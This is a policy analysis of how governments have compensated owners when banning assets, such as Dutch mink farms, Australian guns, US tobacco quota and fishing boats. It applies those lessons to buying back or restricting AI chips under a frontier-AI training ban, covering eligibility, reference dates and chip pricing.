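At €24 a pelt, the standard farm earned nothing for its owner's labour, so the ministry compensated owners for that labour separately. It assumed that owners would need time to find other work, and paid each full-time owner a standard income of €66,500 for the first year and half that for each of the next two. Owners who found a job sooner kept the money. Part-time owners received a share based on a 38-hour week. For example, a farm with two full-time owners and a third who worked 24 hours a week counted as having 2.63 owners and could claim about €350,000.

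The formula covered 60% of severance because farms would probably have had to dismiss some workers in 2024 anyway. The €5 was for breeding females that farmers would normally have sold abroad. A transport ban prevented these sales, so farmers had to kill the animals for their fur, which was worth slightly less.

The table below shows the calculation for a farm with 10,000 female mink, one full-time owner and no staff. The last column is for an identical farm where the authorities had already killed the mink.

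| | Active farm | Farm already culled |
|---|---|---|
| Lost income (10,000 × €51 × 3) | €1,530,000 | €1,530,000 |
| Cost of restocking (10,000 × €38) | – | –€380,000 |
| One full-time owner | €133,000 | €133,000 |
| Lost exports (10,000 × €5) | €50,000 | – |
| Total loss | €1,713,000 | €1,283,000 |
| Less 15% | –€256,950 | –€192,450 |
| Payment | €1,456,050 | €1,090,550 |

The culled farm receives €365,500 less because it would have had to buy new breeding animals before producing again, and it had no females left to export. But the state had already compensated it for the animals it lost. At the ministry's rate for culled farms, €37.50 per female, that would come to about €375,000 for 10,000 females, so the lower payment mostly avoided paying for the same animals twice.

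Farmers could apply from 1 March 2021 and received an advance of 20% of the amount they claimed. The ministry chose 20% because it expected to settle each claim within six months, a sixth of the three lost years, and rounded up. It calculated the advance before subtracting the 15%, so the active farm in the example would get €342,600, or nearly 24% of its final payment. Farmers had to agree in writing to repay any excess with interest. The state paid interest on the rest of the compensation from the day it received a complete application, and covered reasonable fees for accountants and lawyers.

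### Which farms qualified

A farm needed a valid permit on the reference date, 28 August 2020, when the government announced the early closure. Severance counted only for workers hired by then who lost their jobs afterwards, so farms could not hire staff just to claim severance for them.

The reference date also protected farmers who acted early. A farmer who tore down a shed or sold the cages in September 2020 could still claim, using a contractor's or scrap dealer's invoice to show that the farm had been ready for use on 28 August. Without this rule, farmers would have had a reason to keep everything in place until they were paid. Ouwehand suspected that some were already keeping their animals to get a better deal, but Schouten denied that any bargaining had taken place.

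The ministry counted the females each farm was permitted to keep rather than those it actually had. It used the lowest of three figures: the number on the environmental permit, the number on the nature permit if the farm had one, and the number the farmer had registered under the 2013 law. Farmers were therefore not paid for animals they had added illegally. Ouwehand also wanted the state to punish those farmers.

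It also meant that the state paid for unused capacity. Some farmers had kept no mink in 2020, which is common in the industry when prices are low. They could claim compensation if they showed, for example with photographs, that they could have restarted immediately on 28 August. The ministry then paid them at the same lower rate as culled farms, €115 per female before the 15% deduction. *Onderbouwing en Evaluatie van het voorstel (CW 3.1.)*, a budget note on the bill, counted 54 empty sites out of 180 and described the reasons as probably economic. If so, the three lost years may have been worth little to those owners, but the formula assumed that they would have filled their sheds every year and sold every pelt for €24.

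### The 15% deduction

Dutch law requires the state to compensate a business for a lawful measure only if the loss goes beyond what the business should have expected. The courts have generally treated animal disease, and the government's response to it, as an ordinary risk of keeping animals, so the mink farmers might have received nothing.

The ministry gave several reasons for a low deduction. Mink farmers, unlike other livestock farmers, could not restart after an outbreak. They could also reasonably have relied on the date in the 2013 law, and disease had rarely affected mink before. The ministry's adviser, the valuation firm Van Ameyde, recommended 10% to 20%, and Schouten chose 15%. The active farm in the example would have received €1,541,700 with a 10% deduction and €1,370,400 with 20%.

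The ministry rejected the alternative of paying only for losses above a threshold because some farmers might then have received nothing, although the government had already accepted that they shouldn't bear the whole loss. A threshold would also normally depend on each farm's turnover or profit, which would have made payments harder to predict.

Bromet cited the court rulings on animal disease and asked why the deduction wasn't 20%. Schouten answered that the ban was permanent and came earlier than farmers could have expected, and that 15% was not unusual in earlier cases. Those reasons support a low deduction but don't show that 15% was fairer than 20%, so the exact figure was partly a matter of judgement.

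### What the early closure cost

The government set aside €150 million, of which €130 million was for farmers and €20 million for running costs. Schouten's *Voortgang verbod pelsdierhouderij* (2021), a November progress letter to parliament, reported that 147 firms had applied for compensation for 180 sites. The agency handling the claims had settled 91 applications and rejected two. Another 50 firms had received an advance but no final decision, and four applications were under review.

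By then the agency expected payments to exceed the €130 million by €12.6 million, or almost 10%, mostly because more owners worked on the farms than it had assumed. Each extra full-time owner added €113,050 to a payment after the deduction, so about 110 more owners than expected would account for the whole overrun.

The ministry had predicted the number of sites correctly, and it could check the number of permitted females against permits and the 2013 registrations. It had no similar record of how many owners worked on each farm. Firms had to supply this information, and a family business had a lot to gain from showing that a relative was a working co-owner. Outside experts had to examine this question in 31 applications, in some cases because the company structures were complicated.

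Members of several parties thought a €20 million reserve for running costs was too much. Lodders, a Liberal, calculated that this was about €140,000 per firm, enough to employ at least two officials on each for a year. The ministry seems not to have needed it all, because Schouten planned to cover the overrun with unspent money from the reserve. That would leave about €7 million for running the scheme, or roughly 5% of total spending. The agency only had to check documents, and farmers disposed of the animals themselves.

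Schouten warned that the remaining decisions and appeals could raise the cost further. Her forecast of €142.6 million averages about €970,000 per applicant. The government had also set aside €36 million for related measures, including a new round of grants for demolition and conversion. The Party for the Animals estimated the total cost to taxpayers at more than €200 million, including compensation for culled animals.

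Many members considered this too generous. De Groot, of the centrist party D66, said the payments were hard to explain to café owners, whose businesses the country wanted to keep but who received far less. Futselaar, a Socialist, pointed out that farmers had already had seven years of notice and were now getting a buyout as well. Bromet supported the payments, arguing that a government that makes a promise and then changes its mind should pay for it. Suppliers and transport firms received nothing because the government treated their losses as indirect.

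The closure ended mink farming in the Netherlands, but farmers could sell their cages and other equipment abroad. The government said forbidding these sales would violate the farmers' property rights because such a ban would serve no Dutch public interest. The government also had no power to stop them from farming mink in another country, and officials had no figures on how many planned to do so.

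### The €300 million claim

Geurts told the committee that the industry's expected damage was about €300 million, more than twice the €130 million set aside for farmers. Schouten replied that the industry had not fully supported its figure and had assumed a much higher pelt price. Pelt prices vary widely from year to year. Van Ameyde recommended using past prices and leaving out the peak of 2010 to 2013, which gave a pelt price of €20 to €30, and Schouten chose €24.

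The choice of price had a large effect because a farm's costs stay the same when pelt prices rise, so the farmer keeps the whole increase. The table shows the results for the active farm with 10,000 females at different prices, with the rest of the formula unchanged.

| Pelt price | Yearly value per female | Payment to the farm |
|---|---|---|
| €20 | €29 | €895,050 |
| €24 | €51 | €1,456,050 |
| €30 | €84 | €2,297,550 |

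A pelt price 25% higher than €24 would therefore have raised the payment by 58%. Raising it in the same proportion as from €130 million to €300 million would have required a price of about €38, or €34 if the state had also dropped the 15% deduction. Both prices are above Van Ameyde's range. This check is rough, because the industry may have included other losses, but it suggests that the industry's figure depended on a return to unusually high prices.

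Schouten's price of €24 was not clearly too low either. It was slightly below the middle of the range, and Futselaar described the 2020 market as dramatically bad. Using prices at the time might have lowered the compensation, and using prices from the best years would have raised it a lot. Anyone who compensates owners for lost future income has to choose which years to base it on, and owners will usually argue for the years that favour them.

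### Payments that fall with delay

The Dutch scheme rewarded waiting and penalised some of the farmers who had left first. A farmer who had received a demolition grant by 28 August 2020 and pulled down the sheds could claim nothing for the three lost years, because the scheme compensated only for losses caused by the early closure. Another farmer with the same permit who had left the sheds empty but intact could claim more than €1 million for a site with 10,000 female mink. Futselaar called this sour for those who had already stopped.

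A government can instead encourage owners to close early by reducing the payment each year. Poland's recent ban on fur farming reportedly works this way, with higher payments for farms that close earlier. Each year, an owner then has to weigh another year's profit against the drop in the payment.

Suppose a government offers €500,000 to a farm that closes in the first year and €100,000 less for each year of delay. A farm that makes €60,000 a year loses €40,000 by staying open another year, so its owner should close immediately. A farm that makes €150,000 a year gains €50,000 by staying open, so its owner should wait until the final date. The farms that cost least to close therefore close early, and the government pays the most profitable ones little or nothing.

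In a fishing buyback, adverse selection can leave the most productive boats fishing permanently. Here it only delays the closure of the most profitable farms, since every farm has to stop by the final date. But if those farms also do the most harm, the government may need a steeper reduction or an earlier deadline for them.

The payments must also fall faster than owners expect the government to improve its offer. Dutch farmers who demolished their sheds before August 2020 accepted the terms then available, and the state later paid far more to those who had waited. An owner who remembers that might reasonably ignore a falling payment and wait for the next law.

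## Deciding whether owners of AI assets must take part

The four programmes gave owners different amounts of choice about taking part. A government that banned frontier AI would have to decide how much choice to allow before it set any prices. In the table, the Pacific groundfish auction represents the fishing buybacks. Figures in the columns marked † can't be compared between rows.

| Programme | Who had to take part | Price rule | Who paid | Payments to owners† | Share removed† | Main failure |
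|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian firearms, 1996–97 | Everyone with a banned gun | Published list, at March 1996 values | Taxpayers, through a one-year levy | A$304 million | 40–80% of banned guns, by estimate | Nobody knew how many banned guns existed |
| US tobacco quota, 2004 | Every quota owner | $7 a pound for owners, up to $3 for growers | Tobacco companies, and probably smokers | $9.6 billion | All quota, but only 14% of output after four years | Paid growers who rented quota and had lost little |
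| Pacific groundfish boats, 2003 | Nobody | Owners' bids, ranked against past revenue | The remaining boats, plus taxpayers | $45.7 million | Boats with 40% of the trawl fleet's revenue | Bidders faced little competition |
| Dutch mink farms, 2021 | Every farm | Formula for lost income, less 15% | Taxpayers | €142.6 million (forecast) | All mink farming in the country | Farmers who had left early got less than those who waited |

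The payments are in different currencies and the prices of different years, and they exclude running costs. The mink payments covered three lost years, whereas tobacco owners gave up a right with no end date. The shares are of guns in one row, and of legal rights, fishing revenue and a whole industry in others.

Three of the programmes bound every owner, but the Australian one still missed many guns because owners could hide them. USDA ended the quotas by changing its own records, and nobody can run a mink farm in secret for long. AI chips fall somewhere between guns and mink farms in how easily they can be hidden. A data centre with 100,000 chips is hard to miss, but 16 H100s fit in two servers.

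For AI, what follows is reasoning from these cases and from estimates of who has the hardware.

### What a voluntary offer would bring in

Owners of fishing boats tended to sell the ones worth least to them, and chip owners would probably do the same. Suppose two clusters have the same rated capacity and each rents for $10 million a year. The old one costs $7 million a year to power and maintain and has two years left, so it is worth about $6 million to its owner. The new one costs $4 million a year to run and has five years left, so it is worth about $30 million. If a government offered $15 million for any cluster of that capacity, it would buy the old one for about $9 million more than it is worth, and the owner of the new one would not sell.

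A flat price per H100-equivalent would make this worse, because that unit counts only peak arithmetic speed. *AI chips*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity as usually counted grew 2.6 times. Newer chips are therefore worth more to their owners than their H100-equivalent rating suggests.

Fishing agencies had a similar problem when they paid for boats by tonnage or engine power. *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks* explains that such prices favour inefficient owners, and that pricing by catch or revenue comes closer to what a boat actually does. Pricing chips by revenue would be risky, though, because a chip that sits idle and earns nothing could later be used to train a model. A government enforcing a training ban therefore has to consider capacity whether or not anyone is using it.

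Even a generous offer might miss most of the stock of chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity tripled during 2025. If a government had bought every chip more than a year old at the end of 2025, it would have removed about a third of that capacity. The sellers could have spent the money on newer chips, as some New England skippers bought other boats.

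The leading developers would have the least reason to sell, and some own little of the computing capacity they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, so the offer would go to the companies that own the chips, which would compare it with the rent they receive. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of another, from xAI, now part of SpaceX. Epoch AI suspects that the price includes a large premium. Even so, one year's rent could exceed the total that the tobacco buyout paid over ten years.

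Refusing to sell would also become more profitable as others sold. After the Pacific buyback, the average remaining trawler earned about 47% more, mostly by catching fish that the sellers had left behind. An AI developer that kept its chips while rivals gave up theirs could expect to gain those rivals' customers.

### What a few holdouts could do

A fishing buyback achieves much of its purpose if it removes 40% of a fleet's catch, but a ban meant to stop anyone from training frontier systems fails if one capable developer continues. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce international AI agreements, describes the usual approach. The parties set a compute threshold, the amount of computing capacity that makes a violation possible, and verify all capacity above it.

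The threshold can be quite low. If larger clusters worked at the speed per chip that Scher and colleagues assume for 16 H100s, which is optimistic, they would reach the proposed training ceilings in these times:

| Chips outside the scheme | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (international drafts) | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP (House bill) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 12 days | 4 months |
| 10,000 H100s | 1 day | 12 days |
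| 200,000 H100s, about 1% of world capacity sold by the end of 2025 | Under 2 hours | 14 hours |

Both ceilings are well below the frontier, so a holdout that reached one wouldn't necessarily have built anything dangerous. An actual frontier developer's capacity is a fairer test. xAI had roughly 3% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. A voluntary scheme that collected 97% of all chips would have done better than the Australian Capital Territory did with a gun register and criminal penalties. Even so, a developer of xAI's size could have kept all its chips.

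One owner who keeps a large cluster matters much more than many owners who each keep a few chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI chips together. The article reports that the largest successful training run spread across separate sites has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model. A thousand owners with ten chips each would struggle to combine them for training. The case for requiring owners to take part is therefore strongest for large clusters, unless researchers get much better at training across distant sites.

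### Who a compulsory scheme would reach

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, mostly in chips of its own design, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together held just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. Everyone else, including xAI and the smaller cloud companies, held the remaining quarter.

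The companies that train frontier models are a different list. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025, which include capacity used for research and for running models:

| Developer | Capacity used (H100-equivalents) | Who owns most of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google |
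| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta |
| xAI | 0.62 million | xAI |

The figures are very uncertain, and Google DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. But the five together probably used less than half of the world's working capacity. The rest ran advertising and recommendation systems, smaller models and other companies' cloud services. A law that made every owner surrender every chip would therefore mostly take hardware that wasn't training frontier models, and it would pay cloud companies for losing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic depend on.

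Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. China's share is higher than in the ownership figures partly because this estimate counts chips by location rather than by owner. Smuggled chips could also explain much of the gap.

Congress could therefore reach most of the world's computing capacity without a treaty. But if 28% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were outside the United States, 5.6 million would be beyond its reach, more than three times what OpenAI was using. Even if China enforced the same rules, about 3.6 million would remain elsewhere. Compulsion by the United States would stop today's leading AI developers but leave foreign competitors with the hardware to continue.

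Compulsion is simpler with so few owners. Astral Codex Ten argues that AI chip factories would be easier to regulate than makers of the anti-anxiety drug Xanax, because the factories are fewer and belong to bigger companies. The same applies to the largest data centres. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites that held an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity in September 2026. An inspector could visit all 86 in a few months, whereas Australia had to deal with hundreds of thousands of gun owners. But five very rich companies can hire lobbyists and fight a law in court for years, which gun owners in Tasmania mostly couldn't.

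Legal ownership may be more complicated than these figures suggest. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to companies informally and warns that outside investors own part of some data centres through joint ventures, while other data centres serve as collateral for loans. A compulsory scheme would have to decide whether to pay the operator, the investors or the lender. It could withhold payment until they agreed, as USDA did with disputed tobacco quota, but it would need to take the hardware at once.

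Requiring owners to take part would also do little about chips they already hide. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, about as much computing power as xAI used. Court cases and press investigations account for almost 300,000. The rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling, so the total could be far off. Selling these chips isn't illegal inside China, so the Chinese government could buy them without rewarding a breach of its own laws. An American offer, however, would repeat Australia's mistake of paying for machine guns that were already illegal.

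### Where voluntary sale could still help

Small owners are the clearest case for a voluntary buyback, because the two international drafts wouldn't require them to register and the ban would survive if some refused to sell. Scher and colleagues expect few of these owners' chips to be unaccounted for once governments have listed the bigger clusters. A standing government offer would give small owners a lawful buyer, and anyone trying to assemble a secret cluster would have to outbid the government.

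Before a ban, a government can't require owners to give up their chips, so it can only offer to buy them. It might buy unsold stock from manufacturers, or older chips that data centres are replacing, which could otherwise end up with smugglers or in places nobody inspects. Adverse selection does less harm here because the government wants the old chips. But an early purchase could backfire if the seller used the money for new hardware, so the contract would have to require the seller to reduce its total capacity for some years or return the money.

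Early purchases might also lead companies to build more data centres in the hope of selling to the government later, just as fishing buybacks may encourage owners to expand their fleets. A government could reduce this incentive by buying only chips delivered before it announced the programme.

Governments could also keep buying chips from willing owners after a ban, to make the ban harder to reverse. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft agreement leaves chips in existence, so a country that openly abandoned it might be able to build superintelligence before others could stop it. If governments dismantled both the chips and the factories that supply them, starting again might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips anyway because of the services they provide. A government that agreed with them could still buy chips from owners who could no longer cover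 their costs by running existing models.

### Whether to pay at all

Governments can choose whether to pay mainly when owners keep their chips and lose only some of the uses, or in countries whose law requires less compensation than the US Constitution does.

The political argument for paying owners is that it weakens opposition. Australia compensated owners when it banned their guns, although the Port Arthur massacre surely did more to change ministers' minds. *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks*, relying on personal communications, reports that attitudes to regulation improved after the Pacific groundfish buyback and that catch shares would have been unimaginable before it. But the owners whose attitudes improved had stayed in the fishery and were making more money. A ban on frontier training would leave no frontier developers in business to benefit in the same way.

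AI companies may also want far more than any government would offer. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Investors who hope for more growth like that would be unlikely to drop their opposition to a ban for the price of some chips, especially chips that belong to Amazon and Google. Payment would probably do more to win over cloud companies, which can use their hardware for other things or rent it to other customers.

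Payment can also get owners to hand over assets sooner, unless they expect a better offer later, as owners of expensive rifles in New South Wales did in 2026. To get chips quickly, a government would have to set its payment schedule once and pay less the longer owners waited.

The argument that paying owners reduces hiding is weaker for chips than for guns. A ban makes a hidden chip more valuable to anyone still willing to train, and smuggled chips in China may already sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Owners could get more by selling illegally than from an official payment at the pre-ban market price, so the government would also need serious penalties. Payment probably works best on owners who don't want to break the law but would be ruined by obeying it, such as a small cloud company with loans to repay.

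Paying the people who know where the chips are might cost less than paying the owners. Scher and colleagues propose relying partly on interviews and whistleblowers to find violations. Fishing buybacks usually paid only the owners, but an Italian programme for clam boats paid €130,000 for each boat withdrawn and €6,500 to each crew member who gave up dredging. A government could similarly pay engineers who left frontier work. This would add little to the cost of buying data centres, and some of those engineers are the people a secret project would need to hire.

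The most common moral objection is that payment rewards companies for building the hazard. Company leaders can't easily claim that they didn't foresee the danger. Scher and colleagues quote Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in 2015, and cite Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, putting the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. Dutch courts denied mink farmers compensation for the 2024 closing date partly because the farmers could have foreseen a ban, and a government could treat AI developers the same way.

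Supporters of payment can answer that buying chips and training models was lawful, and that much of the money would go to companies that had only rented out computers. A regional cloud company with a few hundred chips did little to create the danger. The case for taxpayers fully compensating Google is weaker, because it owns the most chips and also trains frontier models. A government could pay small owners in full and large ones in part, though the United States couldn't do this for chips it seized outright.

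At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, buying back the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of that year would cost about $625 billion, some 65 times the tobacco buyout. The hardware's true value would be lower, since newer chips cost less for the same capacity and older ones have worn, but companies have bought many more chips since then. No legislature is likely to approve that sum for hardware it would then destroy.

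The government wouldn't have to buy every chip. Most could go on running existing models, so it could compensate owners for the value those chips lost and buy only the ones it needed to remove. It could also make the industry contribute, as the tobacco and fishing buybacks did, but an offer of public money may make owners less willing to do so. *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks* relates an anecdote from Norway, where boat owners had a preliminary plan to finance their own buyback and shelved it once they learned that the government was willing to pay.

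### A sudden ban with payment, or years of notice

The Dutch mink law of 2013 gave farmers eleven years to earn back their investments, which shows that a government can give owners advance notice instead of paying them. Owners of AI chips would need much less notice because chips last only a few years. A ban announced three years ahead would let many of them recover most of what they had spent, at no direct cost to taxpayers.

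The drawback is that frontier training would continue for three more years. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If total capacity grew at that rate for three years, it would be about 16 times larger. If the computation needed to reach a given level of capability kept falling threefold each year, it would fall by a factor of 27 over the same period. Together, these changes would multiply developers' effective computing capacity by more than 400.

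That projection is probably too high. Spending on AI hardware and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and Epoch AI doubts that it can keep growing this fast without transforming the economy. Announcing a ban would also discourage some buyers, but it would give developers a reason to hurry, because the international drafts let owners keep running models trained before the rules took effect. A company that expected to rely on its last model for decades would make that model as capable as it could.

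Scher and colleagues object to waiting because nobody can reliably predict when a new system will become dangerous. If a developer trained such a system during the notice period, governments would have to control who ran the finished model as well as stop further training, and that would require much more intrusive monitoring. More chips would also spread to more places in the meantime. They think even a short staged deadline for declaring chips could give states time to hide some.

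The choice between giving owners notice and paying them depends mostly on how soon catastrophic AI systems seem likely to arrive. Three years of notice saves money and could be reasonable for someone who thinks such systems are at least ten years away, but someone who thinks they might arrive within those three years should prefer to pay.

A government could stop frontier training immediately but let owners run existing models for the rest of the hardware's life. Mink farmers had no such second use for their sheds and cages. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing capacity for research and training and the rest to run models for customers. If a ban shifted much of the research and training capacity to running models, chip rents would fall, and the drop would be a rough measure of what owners had lost.

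### A decision rule

The rule below assumes that the ban aims to stop every developer, that governments can find the large clusters, that inspectors can tell training from running a finished model, and that the United States and China both enforce it.

1. Make the training ceiling and the registration of large clusters compulsory from the first day, whether or not anyone has agreed on payment.
2. Where inspectors can verify what a registered cluster is doing, let the owner keep it for permitted uses, and buy only from those who want to sell.
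3. Where they can't, require surrender at a price fixed in advance, and settle disputes about the money afterwards.
4. Below the registration threshold, keep a voluntary offer open and accept that some owners will ignore it.
5. Give notice instead of payment only for uses that could safely continue until the deadline, which rules out frontier training for anyone who thinks the danger is close.

If inspectors can't tell training from other work, step 2 no longer applies and every large cluster falls under step 3, which brings the cost much closer to the $625 billion. If other countries don't enforce the ban, a government that carries out all five steps could end up only paying its own companies to fall behind foreign competitors.

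## Listing and pricing AI chips

A government that pays for AI chips needs a list of covered hardware, a date for counting it and a rule for pricing it. No government appears to have published such a list, so the five steps below are proposals based on earlier buybacks and 2026 chip prices. They apply both to chips that a government takes and to chips that owners keep under limits, because payment for a lost use also depends on what the chip was worth before.

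### Step 1: Decide which hardware counts

A buyback that identified chips by product name would be easy to evade, because manufacturers could keep releasing new versions that the list didn't yet cover. When the United States restricted chip exports to China, Nvidia sold slower versions that the rules still allowed. Epoch AI lists the A800 and H800, which the United States banned in October 2023, and the H20, which it banned in April 2025.

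Performance is a better test. The treaty draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* counts one H100 as 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second and covers hardware built for other purposes if owners could use it effectively for AI. Scher and colleagues think there is no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips, so they count computing capacity, which brings in some gaming hardware. In September 2026 Chinese dealers were offering machines with eight of Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming cards, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *Indexes Edge Up for Two Cards; H200 Rental at 98,000*.

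Both drafts require owners to register clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. Two ordinary eight-chip H100 servers total exactly 16 and need not be registered, but with a third server in the same building, all three must be. Chips in different places count as one cluster if they share a connection faster than 25 gigabits a second or work on the same job. The drafts forbid owners to split a cluster to avoid registration. A payment scheme could give owners reasons to split or combine clusters, so it should pay the same price per chip above and below the threshold.

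The list then needs a decision on everything around the chips.

| Item | Covered? | What the government pays |
|---|---|---|
| Working chips | Yes | Listed price for the model |
| Spare chips | Up to a cap | Listed price |
| Broken chips | Yes | A small fixed sum |
| Rest of the server | If the owner hands it over whole | Listed server price |
| Networking equipment | Yes | Its value, if the owner surrenders it or a limit makes it useless |
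| Power, cooling and buildings | No | Nothing |
| Chips on order | No | Deposits the buyer can't recover |
| Unsold chips at the manufacturer | Yes | Production cost |
| Chips held abroad | Once the owner brings them home | Listed price |
| Smuggled or concealed chips | Yes | Nothing, but no prosecution |

The cap on spares would prevent a repeat of Tasmania's A$2 million payment for machine-gun parts. Broken chips have to stay on the register because both drafts treat them as working until inspectors certify their destruction.

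An eight-chip H100 server, including some networking parts, costs about 38% more than its eight chips, according to one estimate that Epoch AI cites. Owners can remove and sell a server's memory and ordinary processors, so a government should pay the server price only for a complete server.

A buyback list could easily omit networking equipment, which brings in 15–20% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. If inspectors slowed the links between chips to prevent training, an owner could keep every chip but lose the value of the network. Power and cooling equipment can serve other computers, so it can stay off the list.

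Chips on order are a large category because the industry is growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that only about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in operation, assuming a three-month lag between sale and use. Chips that had reached their buyer by the reference date should count even if they were still in boxes. The government cannot buy chips that nobody has made yet, and the manufacturer's lost sales on them are a claim for lost business.

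Finished chips that the manufacturer hasn't sold need their own price. Epoch AI estimates that a B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, costs about $6,400 to make. Nvidia's chief executive said in 2024 that the chip would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. Australia paid gun dealers the full retail price for their stock, but doing the same here would give Nvidia several years of ordinary profit margin on chips that had no buyers yet. Paying production cost would avoid that, though Nvidia could argue in court that the market price was the fair one.

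American cloud companies often build data centres in other countries. If the United States paid for a chip that stayed abroad, another government would still control what happened to it. A better rule would let a company claim payment for chips it owned abroad on the reference date, but only after it had brought them back to the United States and inspectors had checked the serial numbers.

A smuggled chip is physically identical to a lawful one, so officials would have to use invoices and serial numbers to tell them apart. They could learn little from the model alone, because Nvidia was due to sell the H200 lawfully in China from 2026. In September 2026 Hong Kong sellers asked $720,000 to $750,000 for an H200 server and refused delivery to mainland China, while a similar server in Shenzhen cost 6 million yuan, well over $800,000. A government that paid anything like those prices without asking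 where the chips came from would guarantee smugglers a buyer.

The safest policy is to offer amnesty but no payment for chips that were exported unlawfully or hidden after the registration deadline. South Australia took in illegal weapons on those terms. A buyer who paid an ordinary price to an ordinary dealer and can show the invoice should still qualify for payment. Some people will keep hiding chips, but if they were paid, everyone else would learn that registering on time earns nothing extra. Small owners who never had to register haven't concealed anything and should get the listed price.

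### Step 2: Fix the reference date

Australia priced guns as of the month before the Port Arthur massacre, and the Netherlands counted mink farms on the day it announced their early closure. A chip scheme needs a single date for recording what owners hold and a longer period for setting prices.

The reference date for holdings should be no later than the announcement of the scheme because companies buy so many chips. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $89 billion in the three months to July 2026, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026). At that rate, if news of a scheme leaked a month before the reference date, owners could add some $30 billion of eligible hardware without any unusual buying. The last day of the previous financial quarter would be better than the announcement date because companies already count their assets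 then.

Officials could check many claims against the sellers' records. According to Epoch AI, four or five customers account for about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. The remaining sales are harder to trace, because Nvidia sells many chips to companies that assemble servers, and its records may not show who bought the finished machine.

Prices swing too much for a single day's price to be a fair basis for compensation. Rents for the H100 and B200 fell about 23% below their January level in the first quarter of 2026 and later rose well above it, according to the Russian report *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026). The H200's rent jumped in late May, fell by about a quarter and then rose again. An average over the twelve months before the announcement would smooth out these swings, but in a rising market it would pay owners less than the latest price, and they would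 complain.

Tobacco quota was cheap partly because buyers expected the government to abolish it. Chip prices don't seem to reflect a similar expectation so far. TecnoAndroid's *NVIDIA B200* reports that resale values in September 2026 were the highest on record, even though the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development. If a ban became likely and prices fell, the government would have to base compensation on prices from an earlier period.

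### Step 3: Choose the price basis

**Purchase cost less depreciation** is the simplest basis to administer. It spreads the cost evenly over the chip's useful life:

value = purchase price × (1 − age ÷ useful life).

Invoices show a chip's price and age. The government could check for inflated invoices using Epoch AI's estimates, which put the average price of an H100 or H200 at $27,000 to $35,000 in 2023 and $22,000 to $30,000 in 2025. Blackwell chips in large racks cost $33,000 to $49,000 each, depending on the version.

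A chip's useful life is much harder to settle. Michael Burry, an investor who thinks technology companies are overstating their profits, puts it at two to three years. Nvidia replies that its customers assume four to six. National Law Review reports that in 2025 Amazon shortened the life it assumes for some of its servers while Meta lengthened its estimate. Burry calculated that using his figure would cut the big cloud companies' reported earnings by more than $176 billion over several years, so owners have reasons for their estimates other than how long a chip lasts. SiliconANGLE expects companies that specialise in AI to settle on about five years.

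One argument that AI chips have short useful lives is that old ones will run out of buyers. Nvidia claims that chips pass from training models to running them and then to general scientific computing. *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), published on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that these later uses have too few buyers to absorb what Nvidia sells each year. Newer chips also do more work per watt, so a data centre with a fixed power supply may earn more by scrapping a working chip and using its electricity for a new one.

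Prices in 2026 have moved in the opposite direction. TecnoAndroid, citing the price tracker Silicon Data, reports that a B200 was worth 158% of its launch price about a year after it became widely available. Older chips were worth well above what three-year or five-year depreciation schedules imply. CITP Blog could still be right once supply catches up with demand, but a government that based its 2026 buyback prices on a three-year life would have paid far less than market value.

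**Resale price** is closer to what an owner could actually get, but nobody publishes a reliable figure.

| Source | What it priced | Price |
|---|---|---|
| ReluTech, a reseller | Used H100 | $15,000–20,000 |
| Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), from a company that rents out chips | New H100 card, July 2026 | $25,000–35,000 |
| Shanghai Metals Market | Complete H100 server in China, September 2026 | 3.21 million yuan, or around $55,000 a chip if it holds eight |

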